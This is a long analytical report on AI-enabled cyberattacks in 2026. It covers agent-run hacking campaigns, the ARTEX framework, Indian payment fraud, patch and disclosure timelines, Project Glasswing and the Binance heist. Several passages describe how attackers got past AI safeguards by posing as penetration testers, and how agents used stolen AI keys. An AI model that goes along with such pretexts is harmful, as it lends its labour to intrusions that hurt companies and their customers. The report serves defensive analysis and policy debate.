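Fagerland did not name the victims, but Reuters identified several by studying the hacker's activity. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses also confirmed breaches, and the other companies did not reply.

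So these hundred breaches caused no known losses apart from some clean-up costs. Reuters could not establish whether the hacker had taken any data, and The Next Web could not confirm all the intrusions. Companies have a reason to play such incidents down, and "no indication" of harm does not rule it out. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems for later use. If so, any thefts may still be to come.

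Other hackers got further. One of those Fagerland watched stole a large set of credit card data, and another told his agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security described an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records. In an October attack on OpenCode, an AI programming platform, the attacker got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their funds, according to Forlini. Some users lost as much as $1,700.

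Victims can lose much more than the attacker gains. In the British survey behind GovAI's estimate, harmed firms put the cost of their worst incident at roughly $10,000 on average. If every breach in the Cairn campaign cost that much, the victims would lose $1 million, or 200 times the cost of the AI, even if the hacker earned only a few thousand dollars. Causing $1 billion in losses would take 100,000 such breaches, which at the campaign's rates would require 1.2 million attempts and $5 million worth of tokens. There might be too few weakly protected shops for this, or getting money out of each one might take too much work, but the price of AI would hardly be an obstacle.

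### The first reported campaign

Attackers had already used cheap AI labour a year earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Because this was espionage, any loss would consist mainly of stolen information, which is hard to price.

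The 80 to 90% figure warrants caution, partly because it comes from the company that sells Claude. It also depends on what one counts. If an agent runs a thousand routine checks while a person makes two decisions, the agent has done nearly all the work measured by actions, but much less measured by decisions. A month after the report, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* noted that the attackers still had to trick Claude, and judged that fully autonomous attacks remained out of reach. Another issue reported that ransomware gangs were also using AI, but always with a human operator.

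In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used about as many techniques as a medium-risk attacker. The group stood out because it used an AI agent to link the stages of the attack. On this account, AI mostly supplied labour, and the group did not need unusually advanced methods.

### ARTEX

GTG-1002 had the support of a state, but by the autumn of 2026 anyone could download software that did much the same thing. One example is ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The user connects ARTEX to a separate AI model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and states an objective in plain language. The program then divides the work among several agents.

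A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it on October 8 because of misuse. Copies still circulate, including a paid version.

On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals had used ARTEX since at least August to automate intrusions, from the first survey of a target to the theft of its data. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI attributed this to their ability, their low price and their lack of visible safeguards when an attacker presents the work as a penetration test. GTG-1002 had also presented its work to Claude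 as penetration testing.

The best-known victims are South Korean. A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against the banks Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana and stole personal data on about 67,000 people. The American security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a 26-year-old in China. South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which they allegedly took about 8.2 million records, mostly with the help of ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

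Attackers broke into ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of other companies' data, and used it to target customer environments in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software. The FBI's notice puts the number targeted at more than 2,250. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attackers gained access to all of them, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describe attempted sign-ins, which is the more likely reading. The security company Huntress counted at least 162 environments that the attackers had entered, about 7% of the total. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China.

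In all these cases, people chose the targets and aims, and the agents did most of the searching and breaking in. The reported harm is stolen records, and nobody has estimated its cost.

Some attackers may make someone else pay the $4 per target by using stolen access to AI models. Amazon set up decoy systems and recorded agents searching for other people's login keys to commercial AI models, then using stolen keys to pay for more searches. Amazon has moderate confidence that the agents ran on ARTEX.

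ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, and Google's researchers find such tools fairly easy to detect for now, according to the Greek site Enikos.gr. This can reduce an attack's chance of success, but an alarm helps little if the attacker needs three hours and the company takes a day to respond.

### Vapor Panda

The fullest account of experts using ARTEX concerns Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group it has tracked since 2021. Over 11 days from October 17, 2026, the group used a single ARTEX installation against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. The agents, which mostly ran on DeepSeek, planned the attacks, tried several routes at once and switched when one failed.

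The human operator did more than the hacker behind the Cairn campaign. Recovered transcripts show the operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). To get into a Greek government body, the operator gave an agent login keys from a 2022 file. The organisation had probably never replaced the keys, and the agent could not have produced the file itself, even with more work. CrowdStrike has not named the body, but the Greek press has linked the case to a breach at the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*.

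The number of successful attacks is uncertain. In its written report, CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations, but it told CyberScoop that about 140 had been victims, a figure that includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The success rate could therefore be anywhere from under 5% to about 70%. Nine is the safer figure to cite, although it is probably too low because investigators can rarely look inside every target. No financial losses are known.

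Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. These figures are a better measure of the agents' speed than of their productivity, since many of the extra commands may achieve nothing.

In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. The cost depends almost entirely on the model. At the per-token cost of AISI's cyber range runs, this would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because actual prices vary with how much of the text the model has already processed. Vapor Panda may have paid even less by running models on its own machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

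Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that divided the work differently between people and AI. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which took three to four days to gain control of the network's main administrator accounts.

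Researchers disagree about how independent the agents have become. Fagerland believes his case shows agents carrying out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group sees no evidence yet of hacking without a person involved, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Much of the disagreement is probably about where an attack begins and ends. The Cairn agents needed no help to break into a shop, but a person had decided to attack shops and would have had to turn the access into money.

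### Unauthorised payments in India

The Indian cases come closest to showing that whole chain. In November 2026 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, and I4C, its cybercrime coordination centre, issued a series of warnings about AI-driven attacks on banks, other lenders and payment companies. According to CERT-In, attackers used public tools, including ARTEX and Cairn, to generate large numbers of attack scripts and adapt them to each target's responses. This cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours.

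The attackers used more familiar methods to get the money out. They sent it to mule accounts (bank accounts that criminals borrow, buy or open under false names), then quickly moved or withdrew it and deleted records, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*. The authorities asked victims to report fraudulent transfers in bulk so that the money could be frozen, and recommended limiting the size of payments. These measures reduce how much attackers can take even when they break in successfully.

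The attackers tended to attack on weekends and holidays, when fewer security staff were on duty. They tested a system with small payments before attempting large ones and returned to some institutions that had not fully fixed their weaknesses, as ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Banks, NBFCs, Fintechs As AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' Cyberattacks Escalate* (2026) reports.

On November 20 CERT-In warned that the fraud had spread beyond the financial sector to companies that handle payments to suppliers and partners. Attackers altered business records or approvals, and the normal payment system then sent the money. It isn't clear whether agents or people made those changes. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) attributes the payments to AI-assisted attacks. Khaleej Times' *India cyber agency warns of unauthorised payment transactions*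 (2026) presents the payments and the AI tools as separate findings in the same advisory.

CERT-In did not say how much money went missing. I4C refers to "multi-crore" transactions. A crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000, so single transfers ran to at least a few hundred thousand dollars. A billion dollars is about 10,000 crore, and nothing published so far suggests a total near that. This is still better evidence of financial loss than the Cairn campaign, because money moved.

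### Has AI raised the number of attacks?

Attacks that rely on AI agents have clearly become more common since August 2026. The FBI, CERT-In, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike have all described cases. Their accounts overlap somewhat, since the FBI's main examples include incidents that CrowdStrike and Microsoft had already investigated, but each organization has also seen separate activity.

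More AI attacks do not necessarily mean more attacks in total. A criminal who switches from working by hand to using ARTEX increases the total only if he also attacks more targets. The Cairn and Vapor Panda campaigns suggest that some attackers do attack more targets. *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (The National Law Review, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that one operator probably could not have reached so many targets manually. But criminals have for decades used ordinary software to scan the internet for weak sites, so 1,200 attempts would add very little to a worldwide total.

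Official bodies have published warnings and examples rather than counts of attacks. The UK's NCSC forecasts that AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, according to Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in November, but that is a count of installations rather than attacks, and some of the owners may be legitimate testers.

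Most of the figures meant to measure growth come from CrowdStrike. According to its *2026 Global Threat Report*, attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. This figure covers only attackers that the company puts in that category, and it could rise simply because more attackers adopted AI. CrowdStrike also told CyberScoop that it had seen roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month had ended. The near-tripling is consistent with the spread of ARTEX, but it may also be due to analysts having learned what to look for.

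A third figure is weaker evidence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that AI agents now trigger leads for CrowdStrike's investigators at 2.5 times the rate that humans do. A lead is only a reason to look more closely, and an agent that a company's own staff use for ordinary work could also trigger one.

CrowdStrike benefits from high attack numbers because it sells protection against the attacks it counts. Its advice after the Vapor Panda campaign included installing software such as its own. In the announcement of CrowdStrike's *2026 Financial Services Threat Landscape Report* (2026), Meyers said that "defenders have to meet AI with AI". According to The Daily Upside, Deutsche Bank upgraded CrowdStrike's shares in early November because the bank's analysts expect AI to increase demand for such firms. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell security products.

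CrowdStrike's figures could still be accurate. Its software runs on its customers' machines, so it can see attacks that nobody reports to the police. But its customers are not a random sample of companies, and outsiders cannot check how it decides that an agent carried out an attack. Other investigators can compare its detailed descriptions of single campaigns with their own evidence, so those descriptions deserve more trust than its growth rates.

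Repeating the British survey of businesses would better test the total, because its random sample covers attacks of every kind. It would still miss some of the change. A firm that finds an intruder in its network usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent entered the commands, and a firm whose website is one of the hundred may not know that anyone got in.

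## The race between finding flaws and repairing them

Cheap attacks are profitable only while software still has flaws to exploit. The AI models that find these flaws for attackers also find them for software makers, who can fix them. Whether AI adds to losses therefore depends partly on who finds a flaw first, and even more on how soon the fix is installed on the machines that need it.

### The life of a vulnerability

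A vulnerability can sit in a program for years before anyone notices it. A well-meaning researcher who finds one reports it privately to the program's maker, who checks the report, then writes and releases a patch. Everyone who runs the program then has to install it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the details by convention stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after the patch if one comes out sooner.

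A machine is exposed from the moment an exploit exists until its owner installs the patch. Releasing the patch can begin this period of exposure, because attackers can study what the patch changed and work out what was wrong.

A small calculation shows which delays matter most. Suppose that every *h* days, half of the owners who still lack the patch install it, and that an exploit appears *t* days after the patch. The average machine is then exposed for

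1.44 × *h* × 2<sup>−t/h</sup> days

| Exploit appears after the patch by | Half of owners install within | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 42 days |
| 1 hour | 30 days | 43 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 13 days |

Cutting the time attackers need from a month to a day nearly doubles the exposure, but cutting it further to an hour adds almost nothing. Installing patches three times as fast reduces the exposure by two thirds. Real owners don't install patches this steadily, and some never install them at all.

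### How AI shortens each step

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws the most. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

AI models became much better at writing exploits in 2026. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report by Halstead and Righetti (2026), compares two Anthropic models on the same Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic also tried Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had recently disclosed. The model produced demonstration exploits for 18 of them, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. These are Anthropic's own results, and Halstead and Righetti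 note that nobody has independently verified them.

The security company Claroty needed "six dollars and 28 minutes" to recreate an attack on a supermarket refrigeration controller with widely available AI tools, according to the Reuters report *AI sharpens cat-and-mouse hacking battle as companies strengthen defences* (Sterling, Rhodes and Ersen, 2026). Claroty had published research on weaknesses in such controllers two months earlier, so its staff already had relevant knowledge.

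Attackers seem to have become faster too. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future said they took an average of 72 hours to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Surnow reports a fall from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026, but this may be exaggerated. If the averages group flaws by year of publication, the 2026 figure is missing flaws that attackers will first exploit years after publication, which the 2018 figure can already include.

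On October 21, 2026, the public learned of two flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Within hours, attempts to exploit them rose from thousands to millions, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Governments and companies from Tokyo to Helsinki took websites offline as a precaution.

Patch writing has sped up unevenly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning tool for businesses, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in companies' own code. Much of the world's shared software is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds in open source software take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

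Installation is the slowest step to change because, although a maker writes a patch only once, thousands or millions of owners each have to learn of it, test it and often restart something that people are using. A patch may also break something, and an owner who has just had an outage caused by one has good reason to delay the next. Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, partly blamed a run of outages in late 2026 on the "unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes", according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

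Owners can still install fixes quickly when they have staff and are frightened enough. The building materials maker Holcim took its website down at about 9:30 on the evening of the PHP disclosure, installed the fixes and had it back online before midnight. Sterling and colleagues report that the German web host Ionos uses AI-assisted tools to install fixes around the clock. AI can therefore speed up installation, but only at firms that let it change running systems.

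### What is known about installation times

The data on this are poor, considering how much depends on them. Halstead and Righetti collected what they could find.

| Period | Software | Share of users or machines with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–14 | Several common programs | Half after 15 to 268 days; 90% after 129 to 799 days |
| 2020 | Windows 10 | 90% after a week |
| 2021 | Windows | 80–90% after a month |
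| 2021 | Microsoft Exchange mail servers | 80% after 10 days; over 92% after 23 days |

The often-quoted figure that half of users have installed a patch after about 100 days comes from the 2008–14 data. The later figures are far better, but they all come from Microsoft and the newest is five years old. Exchange servers may also be atypical, since attackers were widely known to be breaking into them already. The only sign of more recent progress is indirect. Organisations' median time to fix serious flaws found in penetration tests fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2025.

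From this, Halstead and Righetti estimate that owners of widely used software now install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. That seems reasonable for office computers that update themselves, but it is probably too optimistic for a refrigeration controller or an old hospital scanner. If a program runs on 100 million machines and 90% of them have the patch, 10 million are still open to attack.

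### Which steps favour attack and which defence

The GovAI report discusses the factors that determine whether AI makes worm attacks more or less likely. Most of these factors apply to any attack that exploits a software flaw.

| Factor | Whom AI favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear | Both sides can use it |
| Overlap between the flaws each side finds | Unclear | Overlap helps defenders, but different models and prompts may reduce it |
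| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can strike sooner |
| Writing patches | Defenders | Fixes come out sooner |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to three months | AI does less to speed it up |
| Repair before release | Defenders, in the longer term | Makers can remove flaws before anyone runs the software |
| Warnings from large attacks | Defenders, in the longer term | Organisations spend more on security afterwards |

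Halstead and Righetti conclude that releasing a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws raises the risk for between two weeks and three months, unless governments or companies speed up the installation of patches. That range is their estimate of how long owners take to install patches. Defenders might start to have the advantage 6 to 12 months after the tools become available, as software that makers have tested with AI replaces older software. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, and Microsoft releases a major one about every three years.

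The estimate treats a model release as a single event. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a second period of raised risk could begin before the first ended. If every new model finds flaws that the last one missed, the risk stays raised until few discoverable flaws remain.

The 6 to 12 months may also be too short, because a new version protects only those who switch to it. New software can also bring new flaws. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn about "vibe-coding", in which people with little or no programming skill have an AI write software that ends up in company systems. Halstead and Righetti themselves call the long-term effect ambiguous.

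### The theory behind the estimate

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) defines the balance as the amount a defender spends divided by the least an attacker would have to spend to reach a given chance of success. If a firm spends $1 million on security and an attacker needs $10,000 for a 50% chance of getting in, the ratio is 100. A technology that cuts the attacker's cost to $1,000 raises the ratio to 1,000 and so favours attack. That doesn't guarantee more attacks, because the people who could now attack may not want to.

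Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds a random share *p* of them, and defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers are left with

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

usable flaws. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have 9 they can use. At 50% they have 25, and at 90% they are back to 9, because defenders have found nearly everything that attackers find. If both sides always find the same flaws, attackers have none.

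There is some evidence that different parties find the same flaws. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be patched. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws found by Anthropic's models that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

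This version assumes a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it, which ignores the exposure period. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, models that period. They found that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders, and that faster installation could matter more than either. The exposure calculation above also suggests that installation speed matters, since a patch that comes out a week sooner does little for an owner who waits three months to install it.

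Under either theory, the outcome can differ between organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski point to those with old systems and small budgets, which cannot use AI defences even though their attackers have AI. If a large bank and a rural clinic run the same flawed program, AI may leave the bank safer and the clinic less safe.

### How many flaws people are finding

In the third quarter of 2026, the international registry of known vulnerabilities added nearly 37,000 entries, about triple the number a year earlier, according to Sterling and colleagues. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports that Kaspersky found a similar increase, by a factor of 2.9, and that critical flaws rose by a factor of 2.5, to about 5,000. The US National Vulnerability Database added nearly 17,500 flaws in October, another record, according to International Business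 Times.

The figures from individual software makers are more striking. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 in July 2025. Google fixed 433 in one update to its Chrome browser, up from 11 in the equivalent 2025 update.

But Google's own staff had found 401 of those 433. A rising count therefore partly reflects repairs, and some of these flaws would otherwise have stayed in the software for attackers to find. Publishing them mainly endangers owners who don't install the updates, because attackers learn from each published flaw what to look for on unpatched machines.

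By late July the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited had grown no faster than before. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Bloomberg that the numbers did not "back up the doom and gloom prophets". This is a fair point against treating all 37,000 flaws as dangerous. However, the catalogue counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers use against a million websites adds only one entry. The July figures also predate the autumn's wave of attacks by AI agents.

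Kaspersky's data suggest that exploitation has since risen, though much less than discovery. From the second quarter to the third, the number of its users who encountered exploits rose 21% on Windows and 37% on Linux. CNews also reports that some exploits now being published are AI-generated and don't work. Defenders lose time checking them, which delays real fixes.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

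Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The company's May update gives no total for the number of these flaws the partners fixed.

More is known about the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, because Anthropic publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

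| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2, 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and learned of about 100 patches a month. The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, more than 900 of those flaws would still have had no known fix five months later, well past the usual 90 days.

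The real situation is probably better than this, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic may miss those fixes. Some of the reports were also wrong. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked findings at their request, many of which could be false alarms. Outside experts or Anthropic had checked some of the findings that the model rated as serious. Of these, 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

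Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's records after five months and calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of 26,153 findings. That percentage is misleading because the total appears to consist of what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls "candidates", which include every crash or suspicion the model produced before anyone checked it. Garrity's comparisons between the records are more convincing. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger listed 202. The model rated 92% of one group of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51% that severe.

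The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and objecting that the company asks for trust while withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that haven't been fixed, but that doesn't explain why its own totals don't match.

None of the criticism affects Anthropic's main finding that the limit is now people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting patches installed, which is the right change if installation is the slowest step.

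### The "limited window"

On August 27, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter about AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). The letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI), warns that such attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months" and that defenders have limited time to prepare.

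The letter asks every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses almost as urgently as an attack in progress. If patching a system would interrupt an essential service, the letter recommends other protections, such as tighter limits on who can access it. It also says that governments should pay for defence at hospitals, water utilities and local authorities, and that AI companies should provide models, money and practical help.

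The letter doesn't specify how long the window is or set any deadlines, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. Several signatories sell the models and security products that it recommends. But its advice agrees with the evidence on exposure, particularly the request to measure progress by how many organisations are protected and whether fixes work, since counting the flaws found would measure neither.

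One rough estimate of the window is the time open-weight models take to catch up with restricted ones, which AISI in July put at four to seven months.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Those who want to restrict open-weight models stress that users can remove the safeguards. When a model runs on its developer's servers and someone gets around its safeguards, the developer can fix the flaw for everyone and block that user. The safeguards on open-weight models may also be weak to begin with. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

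But Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest closed models did in about 20. So the immediate danger from open-weight models is that attackers can use them to cheaply exploit weaknesses that owners could already have fixed. The campaigns that used DeepSeek's models fit this pattern.

The argument for openness is that defenders need models too and cannot rely on access to closed ones. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Companies in allied countries lost a defensive tool overnight through no fault of their own. International users got Fable back on July 1, with tighter restrictions.

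Even in normal times, few organisations get access to the best closed models. Glasswing had grown to only about 200 organisations by summer, and Surnow reports complaints from prominent security researchers that guardrails make public models nearly useless for their work. Hugging Face turned to an open model in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into its platform for sharing AI models.

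Nobody can take back a downloaded model, which alarms opponents of open models and reassures supporters. Security defenders have long published tools that attackers could also use. But older tools still needed a skilled person to run them, and AI agents supply much of that skill. Openness probably helps defenders with capable staff a great deal. It does little for a small organization that has nobody to run the model or install the resulting patches, while criminals attacking that organization get the full benefit.

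Halstead and Righetti put the question to a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, as part of their survey on worms. Respondents were to imagine a model that would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits a major worm needs. They then compared three ways of releasing it:

- as an open-weight model without safeguards;
- as a closed model that refuses to find flaws or write exploits and resists attempts to get around this;
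- as a closed model for four months, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security testers use a version without refusals, followed by open-weight release.

The median expert and the median forecaster both thought a worm attack costing over $10 billion would be less likely under either closed option than under immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less likely, and some expected little effect. They thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers, while capable groups could get around them or steal the model. Each round had only 17 to 21 people, so the survey is better evidence of what experts worry about than of the size of any effect. The first answers also date from 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

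Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough for defenders, and Glasswing suggests they were right about much of the world's software. Four months is just enough if defenders find a flaw on the first day, patch it in two weeks and install the patch everywhere within three months. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, Anthropic knew of patches for only one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported, and a published patch still has to reach the machines that run the software. A four-month head start would mainly protect people whose software comes from a company with paid security staff and automatic updates.

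## Theft and fraud

Patches do little to stop an attacker who persuades an employee to install malicious software. Thieves stole about $6.3 billion this way from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026. It is the largest cryptocurrency theft on record and probably the largest theft of any kind. Most frauds are much smaller, but together they can also cost more than a billion dollars a year.

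### Why one theft can take billions

A blockchain is a public record, kept on many computers, of who holds which digital coins. A holder moves coins by signing a transaction with a private key, which is a long secret number. A cryptocurrency exchange is a company where people buy, sell and store these coins. Most of its customers never handle a private key, because the exchange pools their coins in its own wallets and signs transactions for them.

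If an exchange holds $5,000 for each of a million customers, a con artist would have to defraud 200,000 of them, one by one, to take $1 billion. Someone who gained control of the exchange's signing system could take up to $5 billion in a single theft.

Blockchain transfers are also final. A bank that notices a fraudulent payment in time can often get it back from the receiving bank, but nobody can reverse a transfer of bitcoin. The permanent loss is therefore roughly

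money the signing system can move × share taken before the company stops it × share that nobody freezes

The first term can be very large. Binance held about $162.8 billion for its customers, according to Antena 3's *O unitate de hackeri de elită și un laptop compromis*, so the thieves' $6.3 billion was about 4% of the total. Mark Karpeles, who ran the Mt Gox exchange until thieves ruined it, said in *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026) that Binance appeared to have split its assets across several systems. If so, the split may have prevented a much larger loss.

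Exchanges keep some coins in hot wallets, which are online so that customers can withdraw quickly, and others in cold wallets, which are offline. Binance has found no evidence that the thieves obtained its private keys. The thieves didn't need the keys, because Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that a secure key is little help once an attacker controls software that has permission to use it.

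### How the thieves got into Binance

Binance published its first incident report on November 3. *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The incident report is preliminary and is Binance's own account, but independent security firms are reviewing the findings.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

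In September, someone posing as a project director messaged a second engineer on a genuine recruitment site. The engineer's profile mentioned his work at Binance. After several interviews, including one with the supposed chief executive of a fake company, he downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.

On October 20, the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer they had tricked in June, and it had permission to install programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they used that permission to run a script that reached the signing service.

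*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves then took 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five hot wallets in four minutes. Most of the theft took about 20 minutes. The thieves had also used a legitimate feature of the Ethereum blockchain to give their own program some control over a Binance wallet, so they could still move coins after Binance halted withdrawals. Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack* reports that they were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer.

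The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea on October 31, in an alert quoted by Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI named a group it calls TraderTraitor, which it also blames for the 2025 Bybit theft. Three firms that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs, Chainalysis and Elliptic, had already reached the same conclusion. According to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, part of Chainalysis's evidence was that coins from Binance had mixed with coins from an earlier theft at another exchange, Bitget. Other analysts can check that link on the public record.

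North Korea denies the charge. Kim Jong Un's sister called it a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). President Trump said the United States did not know whether North Korea was responsible, on the same day the FBI said it was.

### Who lost the money

Binance puts the affected assets at $6.34 billion and the amount that other companies froze or intercepted at about $2.85 billion. The thieves therefore got away with about

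$6.34 billion − $2.85 billion = $3.49 billion

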